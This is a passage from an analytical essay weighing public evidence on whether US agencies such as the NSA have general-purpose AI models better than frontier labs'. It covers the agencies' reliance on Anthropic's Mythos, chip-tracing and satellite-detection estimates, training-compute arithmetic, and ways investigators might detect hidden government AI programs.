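Public evidence suggests that the frontier labs have better general-purpose models than any American state program. Much of that evidence comes from what agencies do when they have trouble getting the labs' products.

The NSA was using Mythos in April 2026 even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had called Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later authorized the agency to keep using Anthropic's technology while the chip shortage lasted. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when the White House imposed limits on it. The NSA's reliance on Mythos is more significant because the exception embarrassed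 the Defense Department.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", and asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier. His solution was to buy from several companies. He didn't mention a government model as a fallback, though he couldn't have discussed a secret one.

The idea that agencies buy commercial models as cover fits public contracts better than the $9 billion request, which was secret until officials told reporters about it. A secret request can't mislead the public unless someone plans to leak it. It could still mislead officials who don't know about an even more secret program, but that would be an expensive way to deceive them.

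Computing power provides a separate check on secrecy. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce an international AI agreement, uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. The study estimates that investigators could trace all but roughly a million. According to the study, satellites can usually spot a data center with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by its cooling equipment. Someone actively hiding a site with the equivalent of 100,000 might escape notice, though this would be difficult.

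At the speed used earlier for Anthropic's chips, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s and about 290 days on 10,000. A hidden site could therefore train a model with as much compute as many recent Claude models used. But developing a model also takes compute for experiments. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, and that half would be around 870,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year. A hidden site with 100,000 would have little more than a tenth of that for all its experiments.

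A government also wouldn't have to hide its chips if it could hide what they were used for. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Amazon already runs classified networks for the agencies, so tracing a chip to Amazon doesn't show who is using it. The reported shortage is better evidence than chip counts against a huge classified training effort, because officials complained that agencies lacked the machines even to run the companies' newest models.

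None of this shows what China or other governments have. It also doesn't rule out an American government lead in specialized areas. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency had used AI in various forms for decades. Its specialists may have tools for sorting signals or attacking codes that no company has matched. The evidence against the agencies having a better general model is much stronger, because they could use one for nearly everything they now buy from the companies.

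Government access also makes it less clear what counts as a state program. If Anthropic's engineers adapt Mythos to a secret NSA task inside the agency, the work is classified and government-run, but the underlying model is Anthropic's. The adapted model might do that task better than anything the public can use. That would show that the government had obtained a frontier model, but it would be little evidence about whether a closed program could have built one.

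Secrecy on both sides makes a direct comparison nearly impossible. When the labs released their best models soon after training them, outsiders knew what a state program had to beat. Now an agency could match everything on the market and still trail a lab's unreleased models. An official who has tested both a company's internal model and a secret government one could compare them, but classification prevents the official from describing the government's model, and an agreement with the company may prevent the official from describing the company's.

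Outsiders can estimate a competent program's minimum capability more confidently than its maximum. Any agency with enough chips can run the best open-weight model. Even without its own research, it should therefore trail the labs by only the roughly four months that Epoch AI measured, plus the time that labs keep new models in-house. No comparable reasoning limits what a secret program might have achieved.

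A large secret program would also leave traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that investigators could look for hidden AI projects by tracking chip rentals and hiring, interviewing researchers, and protecting whistleblowers. These signs were easier to interpret when companies were open. A well-known researcher who stops publishing today may have joined a classified program, or may just be working on a new model at OpenAI.
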